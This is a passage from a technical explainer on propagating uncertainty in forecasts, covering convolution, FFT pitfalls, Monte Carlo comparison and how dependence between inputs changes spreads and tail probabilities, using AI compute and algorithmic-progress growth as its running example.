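The result again has N intervals of probability 1/N, so it can serve as an input to the next operation.

With N = 2, the calculation is short enough to do by hand. *X* splits into the intervals 0.4 to 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.8, and *Y* into 0.2 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.8. The four sums run from 0.6 to 1.1, from 0.9 to 1.4, from 0.8 to 1.3 and from 1.1 to 1.6, each with probability 1/4. Condensing the sorted lower ends (0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.1) keeps 0.6 and 0.9, and condensing the sorted upper ends (1.1, 1.3, 1.4 and 1.6) keeps 1.3 and 1.6. The lower half of the distribution of *S* therefore lies between 0.6 and 1.3, and the upper half between 0.9 and 1.6. These bounds enclose the exact halves, which run from 0.6 to 1.1 and from 1.1 to 1.6.

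With N = 100, the method combines 10,000 pairs. Before condensing, the bounds put the chance that *S* exceeds 1.4 between 7.8% and 8.7%. Condensing leaves 100 intervals of 1% each and rounds these bounds outward to 7% and 9%. Rounding outward keeps the answer guaranteed, but it loses precision at every further operation, so a long calculation needs a larger N.

Skipping the condensation is rarely practical, because five inputs with 100 intervals each would produce 100⁵, or ten billion, combinations. *Accelerating Probabilistic Response-Time Analysis* (2025), which estimates the chance that computing tasks miss their deadlines, describes the growth of repeated convolutions as an obstacle to large analyses. The problem is milder on a grid with one fixed step, because many pairs have the same sum. Two inputs with 100 cells each give 199 cells, and five give 496.

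Equal steps in probability are coarse in the tails. If N = 100, a single interval covers everything above the 99th percentile, and for a lognormal input the analyst has to choose where that interval ends. Andrade and colleagues describe a method from Kaplan and Lin that allows smaller probability steps in any region that matters, such as a tail. They say another advantage of this method over Williamson and Downs's is that it uses equal steps in probability, but Williamson also divides the probability scale equally in his own description.

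The enclosing method also works for an input whose shape is uncertain. Suppose an expert's answers fit both a uniform and a PERT distribution. The analyst can take the lower of the two cumulative curves at each value as one bound and the higher as the other, and convolve the bounds. This is valid because raising F_X anywhere in the formula for F_S never lowers F_S. The analyst doesn't have to pick a shape, but the bounds on the result are wider. In the same paper, Williamson and Downs bound the result when the dependence between the inputs is unknown.

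### Convolution by Fourier transform

Direct convolution multiplies every cell of one input by every cell of the other, so doubling the number of cells quadruples the work. The fast Fourier transform (FFT) avoids most of these multiplications. It is a quick way to compute the discrete Fourier transform, which turns a list of M probabilities into a list of M complex numbers. If p_k is the probability in cell k, counting from zero, then entry j of the transform is:

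p̂_j = Σ p_k e^(−2πijk/M), where i² = −1

The transform turns convolution into multiplication. In entry j, multiplying the term for cell g of *X* by the term for cell h of *Y* gives p_g q_h e^(−2πij(g+h)/M), where q_h is the probability that *Y* is in cell h. The exponential depends on g and h only through their sum, so the products p_g q_h for all pairs with the same sum are added together, as convolution requires.

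The analyst puts both inputs on grids with the same step, adds zeros to make the lists long enough, transforms both lists, multiplies them entry by entry and reverses the transform. For the coarse grid of the running example, four entries are enough:

| List | Entry 0 | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of *X* | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Probabilities of *Y* | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
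| Transform of *X* | 1 | (1 − i)/2 | 0 | (1 + i)/2 |
| Transform of *Y* | 1 | −i/3 | 1/3 | i/3 |
| Product of the transforms | 1 | (−1 − i)/6 | 0 | (−1 + i)/6 |
| Reversed transform | 1/6 | 2/6 | 2/6 | 1/6 |

The last row is the distribution from the hand calculation, for sums of 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4.

With N cells, the work for FFT convolution grows in proportion to N log N, instead of N² for direct convolution. At 65,536 cells, the aggregate library's default, N² is about 4.3 billion and N log₂ N is about one million. *Computing fast and accurate convolutions* (Wilson, 2016) reports that a standard library can transform a list of 34 million entries in less than a second. A forecast with two inputs of a few hundred cells each gains little from the FFT, because direct convolution is already almost instant. The FFT is more useful for fine grids and for sums of many inputs.

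The method introduces some errors, the most confusing of which is wrap-around, also called aliasing. Grübel and Hermesmeier (1999), in *Computation of compound distributions I*, explain that it happens because the transform adds cell numbers as a clock adds hours, starting again from zero at the end of the list. With lists of only three entries in the example, the probability of 1/6 at 1.4 would have landed on 0.8, giving 1/3 on each of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2. That looks like a reasonable distribution, but it gives no chance of growth at 1.4.

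Padding both lists with zeros prevents wraparound. If the inputs have m and n cells, each padded list needs at least m + n − 1 entries. If the result's tail is too long for padding to be practical, the analyst can use exponential tilting. Multiplying the probability in cell k by e^(−θk) before the transform, for some small positive θ, shrinks the tail before it can wrap around. Multiplying entry k of the result by e^(θk) afterwards reverses the tilt.

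A finite grid also cuts off the tails of a lognormal distribution, which extend indefinitely. If algorithmic progress is normal in OOM and matches Epoch AI's 80% interval of 2× to 50× a year, a grid that ends at 100× leaves out 3.3% of the probability. The remedy is a longer grid, with more cells or larger ones.

The aggregate documentation gives an extreme example, a model of a company's operational losses in which single losses have such a heavy tail that their mean is infinite. On a grid that ended just above 13.1 million, the computed 99th percentile of the total was 13,107,100, which was the last cell. On a grid twice as long, it was 23,117,100. The 90th percentile was about 3.13 million on both. Rescaling the truncated distribution of single losses to add up to 100% increased the error by lowering the 99th percentile on the longer grid to 13,306,850.

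Rounding makes the FFT inaccurate for very small probabilities. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, and the FFT mixes large and small probabilities in the same sums, so it leaves errors of around 10⁻¹⁶ in every cell. In one of Wilson's examples, the true probability of a tail is 6 × 10⁻¹⁵⁴, but the FFT gives 3 × 10⁻¹⁶. These errors can also produce negative probabilities, which the aggregate library sets to zero.

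Direct convolution avoids this error because it only multiplies and adds nonnegative numbers, so nothing cancels. An error bound in *A Fast and Accurate Numerical Method for the Left Tail of Sums* (2024) implies that convolving a grid of 1,000 cells with itself keeps even the smallest probabilities accurate to better than one part in a trillion. Wilson's algorithm uses FFTs where they are safe and keeps a similar accuracy. Forecasts based on expert bounds don't need this precision, since no expert can distinguish a chance of 10⁻¹⁶ from zero.

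The aggregate documentation warns that the FFT method can "fail spectacularly and without warning" if the user chooses the settings badly. Users can catch many failures by checking that the mean and variance of the result equal the sums of the inputs' means and variances, apart from a small grid error. In the three-entry example, wrap-around lowers the mean from 1.1 to 1.0.

### Monte Carlo simulation compared

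Monte Carlo simulation, the method GAO used for the drone programme, solves the same integral by random sampling. In the version Regan and colleagues describe, the computer draws a random percentile for each input and looks up the input's value at that percentile.

The answer changes from run to run. If the true chance of an event is p, an estimate from n draws has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), so halving the error takes four times as many draws. With 10,000 draws, the estimated chance that *S* exceeds 1.4 would usually fall between 7.8% and 8.9%. Rarer events need many more draws for the same relative accuracy:

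| Threshold for *S* (OOM a year) | Exact chance of exceeding it | Draws needed for a standard error of one-tenth of that chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 50% | 100 |
| 1.40 | 8.3% | 1,100 |
| 1.50 | 2.1% | 4,700 |
| 1.58 | 0.083% | 120,000 |

Constantinides, Dahlqvist and colleagues (2021), in *Rigorous Roundoff Error Analysis of Probabilistic Floating-Point Computations*, stress that even a billion simulation runs can't guarantee a statement such as "99% of outputs fall in this interval", because another billion could contradict it. Enclosing bounds of the kind Williamson and Downs compute provide that guarantee, which matters when engineers certify software. It matters much less for expert forecasts, where the choice of shape for an input can change a threshold probability far more than sampling error does.

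Simulation has an advantage over convolution when there are many inputs. Its standard error depends on p and n but not on the number of inputs, so a formula with 50 inputs needs no more draws than one with two. Convolution handles 50 inputs well if the formula only adds them or only multiplies them. If the formula mixes addition and multiplication, convolution requires a new grid, or a new condensation, each time the operation changes.

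Simulation is also safer if an input appears twice, because each draw uses the same value in both places. Suppose an analyst wants algorithmic progress as a share of total growth, *Y*/(*X* + *Y*), which can only be between 20% and 67%. Convolving *X* and *Y* gives the distribution of *S*. If the analyst then convolves *Y* with *S*, using the formula for a quotient, the calculation treats the two as independent even though *Y* is part of *S*. The resulting shares run from 12.5% to 133%, with a 0.9% chance of a share above 100%.

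Algebra sometimes solves the problem. For example, the share equals 1/(1 + *X*/*Y*), in which each input appears once, so convolution gives the right distribution. But many formulas can't be rearranged this way. Constantinides and colleagues use the similar expression (*X* + *Y*)/*Y* to show why the general case is hard, and their software uses automated logical reasoning to remove impossible combinations. Williamson calls this kind of mistake dependency error and considers it the most important error in calculations of this type. He surveyed many ways to compute convolutions and concluded that the choice between them mattered less than the difficulties that dependence causes.

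Known dependence between inputs is also easier to add to a simulation than to a convolution, which needs extra work such as a separate convolution for each value of a shared cause. Regan and colleagues give the two extreme cases for simulation. Using the same random percentile for both inputs makes them rise and fall together, and using a percentile u for one and 1 − u for the other makes them move in opposite directions. Other methods produce correlations in between. Both approaches still require the analyst to specify the dependence, and Regan and colleagues note that simulation cannot handle dependence that is partly or completely unknown.

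According to the aggregate documentation, an analyst can have only two of speed, accuracy and flexibility. For two or three independent growth rates, convolution is fast and exact enough that sampling offers little benefit. Simulation is the better default once the formula reuses inputs or the analyst wants to try several kinds of dependence. Convolution is then still a useful check, because a simulation with the dependence switched off should reproduce its answer.

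### Why more inputs make the forecast narrower

The relative spread (the standard deviation divided by the mean) is 19% for *X* and 35% for *Y*. For their sum it is 18.9%, slightly below that of *X*. The effect grows with the number of inputs. If n independent inputs have the same mean and standard deviation, their sum has a mean n times as large but a standard deviation only √n times as large, so the relative spread falls in proportion to 1/√n. For inputs like *X*, it falls from 19% for one input to 9.6% for the sum of four and 4.8% for the sum of sixteen.

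When one independent input is above its mean, others are often below theirs, so their deviations partly cancel in the sum. An analyst who wrongly assumes independence will misjudge how much they cancel, and will usually get the centre of the forecast right but its width wrong.

Scientists also face this question when they combine measurement errors. Williamson describes the traditional rule, which is to take the square root of the sum of squares for random errors and to add systematic errors directly. For the standard deviations of the running example, the first method gives √(0.115² + 0.173²) = 0.208 and the second gives 0.115 + 0.173 = 0.289, which is 39% more. Williamson also notes that scientists usually treat subjective uncertainties as independent, although there seems to be no good reason to assume this in advance. The same objection applies to expert bounds, because if one optimistic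 expert supplies every input, the errors are likely to be in the same direction and won't cancel.

Even a small shared cause can undo much of the narrowing if there are many inputs. Suppose each input has a variance of 1, of which 0.1 comes from a cause that shifts all the inputs equally. With two inputs, the variance of the sum is 2.2 instead of 2, so the standard deviation is 5% larger than under independence. With 25 inputs, the separate parts contribute 25 × 0.9 = 22.5 and the shared part contributes 25² × 0.1 = 62.5. The total is 85 instead of 25, so the standard deviation is 84% larger. Splitting a forecast into more inputs and treating them as independent can therefore make it look more precise without adding any information.

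Forecasts over several years have this problem even with only two inputs. Suppose an analyst wants to forecast the growth of effective compute over three years. Convolving three independent copies of *S*, one for each year, gives a standard deviation of 0.36 OOM and a 0.47% chance that growth exceeds 4.2 OOM, a factor of nearly 16,000. But if the experts' bounds describe a steady but unknown rate, the same rate applies in all three years and the total is 3 × *S*. The standard deviation is then 0.62 OOM, and the chance of exceeding 4.2 OOM is 8.3%, about 18 times as high. To choose between the two calculations, the analyst has to ask the experts whether their bounds describe variation from year to year or uncertainty about a lasting trend.

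## How dependence changes sums, products and threshold probabilities

Convolution multiplies the probabilities of the inputs, which is valid only if they are independent. Dependence usually moves the centre of the forecast very little, but it can change the width and tails a great deal. How much they change depends on the number of inputs, how strongly the inputs are related and which result the forecaster wants.

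### The variance of a sum

Let d_X be the deviation of *X* from its mean and d_Y the deviation of *Y* from its own. The sum then deviates from its mean by d_X + d_Y, and the square of this is:

(d_X + d_Y)² = d_X² + d_Y² + 2 d_X d_Y

Averaged over all outcomes, the first two terms are the variances of *X* and *Y*. The average of d_X d_Y is their covariance, so:

Var(*X* + *Y*) = Var *X* + Var *Y* + 2 Cov(*X*, *Y*)

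The covariance equals the correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations. It is zero for independent inputs, which is why their variances add. If high values of one input tend to come with high values of the other, the covariance is positive and the sum varies more than it would if they were independent. The formula holds whatever the shape of either distribution.

*Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) works through an example with two normal inputs whose correlation is 0.5. One has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and the other has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. The covariance is 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 1, so the variance of the sum is 4 + 1 + 2 × 1 = 7, compared with 5 under independence. A simulation with 1,000 draws gave a variance of 7.12.

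With n inputs, every pair adds its own covariance term. If σ_i is the standard deviation of input i and r_ij is the correlation between inputs i and j, then:

Var(sum) = Σ σ_i² + 2 Σ r_ij σ_i σ_j

The second sum runs over all n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If every input has the same standard deviation σ and every pair has the same correlation r, this simplifies to:

standard deviation of the sum = σ √(n(1 + (n − 1)r))

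If n inputs each have standard deviation σ and every pair has correlation r, the standard deviation of their sum is √(1 + (n − 1)r) times what it would be under independence, σ√n. For ten inputs with a correlation of 0.3, this factor is √3.7, or about 1.92.

| Number of inputs | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.05 | 1.14 | 1.26 |
| 10 | 1.38 | 1.92 | 2.53 |
| 100 | 3.30 | 5.54 | 7.77 |

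A correlation of 0.1 barely widens the spread of a sum of two inputs but more than triples it with 100, because 100 inputs form 4,950 correlated pairs. Correlation also limits how much precision a forecaster can gain by adding inputs. If the inputs are independent, the relative spread of the sum keeps falling as more are added, but with a common correlation of 0.3 it never falls below √0.3, or about 55%, of the relative spread of a single input.

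The variance of a sum can't be negative, so a correlation shared by every pair of inputs can't be lower than −1/(n − 1), which is −0.11 for ten inputs. Ten inputs can't all move in opposite directions the way two can. In a long sum, wrongly assuming independence is therefore more likely to make the forecast much too narrow than much too wide.

### The running example at its extremes

Suppose that compute growth (*X*) and algorithmic progress (*Y*) are always at the same percentile, and call that percentile u, on a scale from 0 to 1. Then *X* = 0.4 + 0.4u and *Y* = 0.2 + 0.6u, so *S* = 0.6 + u. Since u is uniform between 0 and 1, *S* is uniform between 0.6 and 1.6.

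Under perfect negative dependence, *Y* is at percentile 1 − u whenever *X* is at percentile u. Then *Y* = 0.8 − 0.6u and *S* = 1.2 − 0.2u, so *S* is uniform on 1.0 to 1.2. High values of one input almost cancel low values of the other, but some uncertainty remains because *Y* has a wider range than *X*.

| Result for *S* (OOM a year) | Perfect negative | Independent | Perfect positive |
|---|---|---|---|
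| Mean | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Standard deviation | 0.058 | 0.208 | 0.289 |
| Central 90% | 1.01 to 1.19 | 0.755 to 1.445 | 0.65 to 1.55 |
| Chance of exceeding 1.1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of exceeding 1.2 | 0% | 33% | 40% |
| Chance of exceeding 1.4 | 0% | 8.3% | 20% |

Converted to growth factors, the central 90% range is 10× to 15× a year in the first column and 4.5× to 35× in the last. Perfect positive dependence gives the largest variance these two inputs allow, but not the largest possible chance of exceeding 1.4.

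Adding the inputs' own percentiles gives the central 90% range in the last column, so anyone who adds percentiles is assuming perfect positive dependence, usually without saying so. Anyone who sets every input to its 95th percentile and gives the resulting "high scenario" a 5% chance of being exceeded makes the same assumption. The error grows quickly with the number of inputs. The sum of ten independent normal inputs with equal spreads exceeds the total of their 95th percentiles only about once in ten million cases.

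### Results that barely move

Dependence never changes the mean of a sum, so a forecaster who needs only the expected growth in OOM can ignore the question.

The middle of the distribution is also fairly stable. GAO's *Correlation between Cost Elements* adds a 90% correlation between related cost elements to the simulated aircraft programme. The median rises only from $2.611 billion to $2.612 billion, while the 80th percentile rises by $24 million. The $24 million is less than 1% of the programme's cost, but more than a tenth of the reserve a manager would need to get from the median to the 80th percentile.

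For a sum that is roughly normal, this pattern follows because each percentile is the mean plus z standard deviations. At the median z is zero, so a larger standard deviation has no effect, but the effect grows with distance from the median. The next table applies this to ten equal inputs with a correlation of 0.3, whose sum has 1.92 times the standard deviation it would have under independence.

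| Chance of exceeding a threshold if independent | Chance with a correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 39% |
| 10% | 25% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 1% | 11% |
| 0.1% | 5.4% |

A forecaster who assumes independence is exactly right in the first row and wrong by a factor of more than 50 in the last. For thresholds below the median, positive dependence instead lowers the chance of exceeding the threshold, because the wider distribution also puts more probability on very low growth. In the running example, the chance that *S* exceeds 0.8 falls from 92% under independence to 80% under perfect positive dependence.

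Dependence can still change the middle of the distribution in two cases. Strong negative dependence can make the distribution so narrow that a threshold slightly above the median falls outside it, as 1.2 does in the running example. And if the inputs are skewed, the median itself can move. For example, suppose two waiting times each have an exponential distribution with a mean of one hour, so there are many short waits and a few long ones. The median of their total is 1.68 hours if they are independent and 1.39 hours if they are always at the same percentile.

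Zero correlation doesn't guarantee that the tails calculated under independence are right either. Ferson and colleagues take two inputs that are each equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 25, and pair their values in ten ways that keep the correlation at or near zero. The variance of the sum is practically the same in all ten, but the chance that the sum is below 14 ranges from zero to almost 30%, compared with 12.5% under independence.

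### Results that move, and in which direction

A forecaster can often predict whether dependence will widen or narrow a result. Let a be the amount by which the result rises when *X* rises by one unit, and b the same for *Y*. For small deviations:

Var(result) ≈ a² Var *X* + b² Var *Y* + 2ab Cov(*X*, *Y*)

Positive correlation between two inputs widens the result if both push it in the same direction, and narrows it if they push in opposite directions. *Ignoring correlation in uncertainty and sensitivity analysis in life cycle assessment* (2016) tested a calculation of this effect on an artificial case of electricity production. The calculation predicted whether including correlations would raise or lower the variance, needed little data and gave approximately the same variance as sampling.

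The running example illustrates results other than the sum:

| Result | Perfect negative | Independent | Perfect positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean growth factor of effective compute | 12.7× | 14.1× | 15.6× |
| Standard deviation of *X* − *Y* | 0.289 | 0.208 | 0.058 |
| Chance that *Y* exceeds *X* | 40% | 33% | 0% |
| Range of *Y*/(*X* + *Y*) | 20% to 67% | 20% to 67% | 33% to 50% |
| Chance that both inputs exceed their medians | 0% | 25% | 50% |
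| Chance that at least one does | 100% | 75% | 50% |

**Products.** Expanding the definition of covariance gives the mean of a product of any two quantities *U* and *V*:

E[*UV*] = E[*U*] E[*V*] + Cov(*U*, *V*)

Suppose two factors are each equally likely to be 1 or 3. Their product averages 4 if they are independent. If they always match, the product is 1 or 9 and averages 5. If they always differ, it is always 3. Dependence therefore changes the mean growth factor of effective compute, although it doesn't change the mean growth in orders of magnitude (OOM). The median growth factor is 12.6× in all three cases.

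Dependence affects the tails of a product as it does those of a sum, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of its factors' logarithms. Ferson (1996), in *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do*, multiplies two lognormal inputs with medians of 2 and 5 and relative spreads of 10% and 20%. If they are independent, the product exceeds 14 in 6.5% of cases. Ferson says that strong positive dependence could double this figure and strong negative dependence could reduce it almost to zero. Applying the formula for the variance of a sum to the logarithms gives 13% if they have perfect positive correlation and 0.03% if they have perfect negative correlation.

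**Differences and ratios.** For a difference, the covariance term changes sign:

Var(*X* − *Y*) = Var *X* + Var *Y* − 2 Cov(*X*, *Y*)

Whether algorithms will improve faster than compute grows depends on the sign of *Y* − *X*. Under independence, algorithmic progress is faster in a third of cases. Under perfect positive dependence it is never faster, because *Y* is below *X* at every percentile except the highest, where they are equal. Dependence affects ratios in much the same way, so positive dependence also narrows the range for the algorithmic share of growth.

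Dependence matters when a forecast compares two options that share an input. For example, two policies may each have a very uncertain cost because both depend on the price of chips, while the difference between their costs is fairly certain. Treating the costs as independent overstates the uncertainty in that difference and makes the choice look harder than it is.

**Joint conditions.** Some forecasts need several conditions to be true. If two conditions have probabilities p and q, the chance of both is pq when they are independent. With dependence, it can be as high as the smaller of p and q, if one condition occurs only when the other does, and as low as zero, if p + q is no more than 1. Ferson and colleagues use probabilities of 0.29 and 0.22, for which the chance of both is 6.4% under independence but could be anywhere from zero to 22%.

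Dependence matters even more when a scenario requires many conditions to hold at once. If three inputs must all exceed their 90th percentiles, the chance is 0.1% under independence and 10% under perfect positive dependence. If only one of the three needs to, perfect positive dependence lowers the chance from 27% to 10%, because the three extreme values always occur together.

### Dependence from one year to the next

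The spread of the earlier three-year forecast depended heavily on whether growth varied independently from year to year or followed one persistent rate. The difference between the two cases grows with time. Over five years, the standard deviation of the total is √5 × 0.208 = 0.47 OOM with independent years and 5 × 0.208 = 1.04 OOM with one persistent rate.

| Growth of effective compute over five years | Independent years | One persistent rate |
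|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.47 OOM | 1.04 OOM |
| Median | 316,000× | 316,000× |
| Mean | 560,000× | 3.1 million× |
| Central 90% | 54,000× to 1.8 million× | 6,000× to 17 million× |

Both columns treat *X* and *Y* as independent within a year. If the two inputs were also perfectly positively dependent, the standard deviation with a persistent rate would be 1.44 OOM, about three times the figure for complete independence. Persistence matters more here, because it multiplies the standard deviation by 2.24 over five years and 3.16 over ten, while dependence between *X* and *Y* can multiply it by at most 1.39.

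A persistent rate is the right assumption when the experts disagree or are unsure about a trend. Epoch AI's 80% interval of 2× to 50× a year for algorithmic progress describes uncertainty about the underlying rate, which doesn't disappear just because several years pass. If an analyst treated the interval as a normal distribution in OOM and drew a new value each year, the 80% interval for the average rate over five years would shrink to about 5× to 20× without any new evidence.

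Treating yearly values as independent suits fluctuations around a known trend, such as those that occur when several large training runs happen to finish in the same year. Even then, assuming independence can make the forecast too wide. If a data centre opens in January instead of the previous December, growth is lower in one year and higher in the next, so the two deviations largely cancel in the total.

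Most forecasts contain both trend uncertainty and yearly noise. If a lasting trend accounts for a share p of the yearly variance and independent noise for the rest, the correlation between any two years is p. The earlier formula then gives a standard deviation of 0.208 × √(5(1 + 4p)) for the five-year total. When half the variance comes from the trend, this is 0.81 OOM, closer to the result for full persistence than for independence.

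An analyst can estimate p by asking the expert for bounds on growth in one year and on total growth over five years, both in OOM. If the five-year interval is five times as wide, the expert expects the same growth rate every year. If it is about 2.2 times as wide, the expert expects each year's growth to be independent of the others. A ratio of 3.5 implies a p of about 0.36. These ratios assume that both answers use the same confidence level and have similar distribution shapes.

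The same problem arises in long-term financial models. According to *Uncertainty propagation in financial models of photovoltaic systems*, treating each year's electricity yield as independent in a solar model means neglecting climate trends across years and assuming that failures and repairs in one year don't affect failures in later years. The paper defends independence as a sensible working choice when data on joint probabilities are missing, but calls the conditions for independence "hardly realistic".

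### Studies of neglected correlation

Published advice on correlation seems to conflict. GAO says that analysts should never ignore it. But Bukowski, Korn and Wartenberg (1995) found in *Correlated Inputs in Quantitative Risk Assessment* that its effects were relatively small. They added, multiplied and divided two variables, using every pairing of normal, lognormal, uniform and triangular distributions. They concluded that the choice of distribution probably affects the result more than whether correlation is included.

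The number of inputs explains much of this disagreement. With two inputs of equal spread, a correlation of 1 widens the sum by only 41%, and a correlation below 0.21 widens it by less than 10%. If one input has five times the spread of the other, it takes a correlation of 0.55 to widen the sum by 10%. In the running example, a correlation of 0.3 between *X* and *Y* would widen *S* by 13%. By contrast, in the earlier comparison of shapes, switching between a uniform and a PERT distribution changed the chance of growth above 5× by a factor of 16.

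In *The Effect of Neglecting Correlations When Propagating Uncertainty*, Smith, Ryan and Evans (1992) looked for rules of thumb about when an analyst can safely ignore correlation. They used standard error-propagation formulas to derive expressions for normal and lognormal inputs with linear correlation. Ferson and colleagues cite this work to support the point that the centre of a forecast can be approximately right under certain conditions when correlation is ignored, but they warn that its spread and tail probabilities can still be badly wrong. Bukowski and colleagues similarly describe the effects as small in the main part of the distribution, but not when the correlation and variances are large.

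Cost estimates for large engineering projects can have a hundred inputs. Smart (2014), in *Robust Default Correlation for Cost Risk Analysis*, calculates the error from assuming the wrong correlation between 100 cost elements with equal spreads:

| True correlation | Assumed correlation | Error in the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 70% too low |
| 0.2 | 0 | 78% too low |
| 0.6 | 0 | 87% too low |
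| 0.6 | 0.2 | 41% too low |
| 0 | 0.2 | 356% too high |

These figures follow from the formula, not from measurements of real projects, and Smart describes the evidence for a typical correlation of 0.2 as limited. The second and last rows compare the same two standard deviations, one 4.56 times the other. Their percentages differ because Smart divides by the true value, which is the larger standard deviation in the second row and the smaller one in the last. Still, 100 cost elements in one project probably have some causes in common. Smart's example is a budget constraint that lengthens the schedule and so affects every element.

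Ignoring dependence can be harmless if a single input dominates the result. Ferson and colleagues examine a pressurised tank that can rupture if the tank itself fails, if a relay fails, or if a pressure switch fails together with at least one of three other components. Assuming independence, the chance of rupture is 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ each time the system operates. Almost all of it comes from the relay (3 × 10⁻⁵) and the tank (5 × 10⁻⁶). When they made two of the three other components always fail together, gave the pressure switch a weak correlation with all three, and made no assumption about the relay's dependence, the chance still lay between 3.499 × 10⁻⁵ and 3.504 × 10⁻⁵.

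In the same tank example, dependence can turn a joint failure from a negligible risk into the dominant one. Under independence, the probability that the pressure switch and another component both fail is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁸. But the pressure switch alone fails with probability 10⁻⁴, and a common cause such as a fire could disable all the components at once. When Ferson and colleagues dropped the assumption of a weak correlation, the upper limit on the probability of a rupture rose to 1.35 × 10⁻⁴, nearly four times the traditional answer.

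In other cases, dependence matters less than ignorance about the inputs. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (Iskandar, 2026) models the decision of how many imported animals to test for a disease. The infection rate and the cost of an outbreak have only rough bounds, while the test's accuracy has precise distributions. Iskandar ran the model under eleven sets of dependence assumptions. With every input independent, the chance that the expected loss exceeds 3 million lies between 0% and 47.7%. Across all eleven sets, the lower limit stays at 0% and the upper limit ranges from 46.2% to 52.5%.

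Iskandar concludes that dependence materially affected the tail of the forecast. A more modest conclusion seems justified, because the range was already almost 48 percentage points wide before any dependence was included. Median losses in Iskandar's ordinary simulations range from 1.38 to 1.45 million, but much of that variation is probably sampling noise, since simulations with the same dependence settings differ by up to 0.05 million.

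Ignoring negative dependence makes a forecast too wide. Annis (2017) discusses the Paris equation, which engineers use to predict how fast cracks grow in metal under stress. The equation is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. When engineers fit it to data, a steeper slope usually comes with a lower intercept, so a simulation that draws the two independently produces many lines that don't fit the data. For example, if the intercept and slope each contribute a standard deviation of 0.3 to the prediction and their correlation is −0.9, the prediction's true standard deviation is 0.13, but assuming independence gives 0.42. Annis calls probabilities from simulations that ignore such correlations "woefully inaccurate" in many cases, and adds that even the trend can be wrong.

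Regulators have responded by asking analysts to state and test their assumptions. EPA, the US environmental regulator, wants them to discuss any moderate or strong dependence between inputs, account for it and report its effect on the results. *Cumulative dietary risk characterisation of pesticides*, a European assessment of pesticides that affect the nervous system, reports threshold probabilities for ten populations, calculated with no dependence and with several degrees of correlation. The experts treated correlations of −0.5 and +0.5 as a reasonable limit on how much dependence could matter, and considered those results when setting the upper bounds on their probabilities.

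## Testing whether inputs are independent

Before convolving two inputs, an analyst needs some reason to believe that they are independent. The analyst can use yearly records of compute growth and algorithmic progress to check whether the two quantities move together, and a panel's answers to check whether experts who give high values for one input also give high values for the other. Either kind of dependence can make a convolution wrong, but the two affect a forecast in different ways.

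### How dependence enters a forecast

The most familiar source of dependence between inputs is a shared cause or trend. *Dependent Failures* (Zio, 2025) describes a system with 14 parallel components, each of which fails with probability 0.2. The system fails only if all 14 do, which has a probability of 0.2¹⁴, or 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, if they are independent. But if all 14 depend on one power supply that fails with probability 10⁻⁵, the system fails with at least that probability, which is about 60,000 times higher. In a forecast of AI progress, the budgets of AI companies could be a shared cause of this kind.

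Dependence also arises when one expert answers several questions. Suppose an optimist thinks compute growth (*X*) is uniform on 0.6 to 0.8 OOM a year and algorithmic progress (*Y*) is uniform on 0.5 to 0.8. A pessimist gives 0.4 to 0.6 for *X* and 0.2 to 0.5 for *Y*. Each expert considers the two inputs independent.

If the analyst averages the experts' densities for each input separately, the results are the distributions in the running example, and convolving them gives an 8.3% chance that *S* exceeds 1.4. This calculation ignores the fact that the same expert gave both high ranges. If the analyst instead convolves each expert's own inputs and then averages the two forecasts, the chance is 33% for the optimist and zero for the pessimist, which averages to 16.7%, twice the first result. This second method implies a correlation of 0.75 between *X* and *Y*, although neither expert believes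 that the inputs are correlated.

Experts who read the same sources can share an error too. If ten experts take their figure for compute growth from one dataset, a mistake in that dataset shifts all ten answers, and asking more people who use it won't reduce the error.

If the dataset also supplies their figures for algorithmic progress, the errors in the two inputs may be negatively correlated. Researchers often estimate algorithmic progress as the improvement in performance that growth in compute doesn't explain. If they overstate compute growth by 0.1 OOM a year, they understate algorithmic progress by about the same amount, and the errors cancel in the sum. A convolution that treats the errors as independent would make the forecast too wide.

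### One failure rate for two valves

A forecast can also use the same uncertain number twice. The classic case comes from nuclear safety, where some accidents happen only if several similar valves fail. Valves fail so rarely that engineers can't estimate a separate rate for each one. *Model Sensitivity Analysis for the Effect of State-of-Knowledge Correlation* (Song and Kim, 2023) explains that they instead pool the data from similar components and assume that all have the same rate. The estimates are then correlated because they come from a common source. *How to Treat SOKC Effects in PSA Quantification* (Choi) calls this state-of-knowledge correlation, and *A Sensitivity Analysis of Interfacing Systems LOCA Frequency* (Kim, Park and Jang, 2014) credits the idea to Apostolakis and Kaplan (1981).

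Let *R* be the unknown failure probability of each of two valves. If the valves fail independently once *R* is known, the chance that both fail is *R*². The formula for the mean of a product, with *R* as both factors, gives:

E[*R*²] = E[*R*]² + Var *R*

Multiplying the two valves' mean probabilities gives only the first term. For example, if *R* is equally likely to be 1% or 9%, its mean is 5%, and 5% × 5% is 0.25%. The correct average is 0.41%, halfway between 1% × 1% (0.01%) and 9% × 9% (0.81%).

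Nuclear engineers often give *R* a lognormal distribution and describe its width by an error factor, the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median. If σ is the standard deviation of ln *R*, then:

error factor = e^(1.645σ)

E[*R*²] / E[*R*]² = e^(σ²)

For an error factor of 3, σ = ln 3/1.645 = 0.668, so the ratio is e^0.446, or about 1.56. Treating the two estimates as independent therefore understates the average risk by more than a third. Song and Kim give the ratio for n components as e^(n(n − 1)σ²/2), which is 3.8 for three components with the same error factor.

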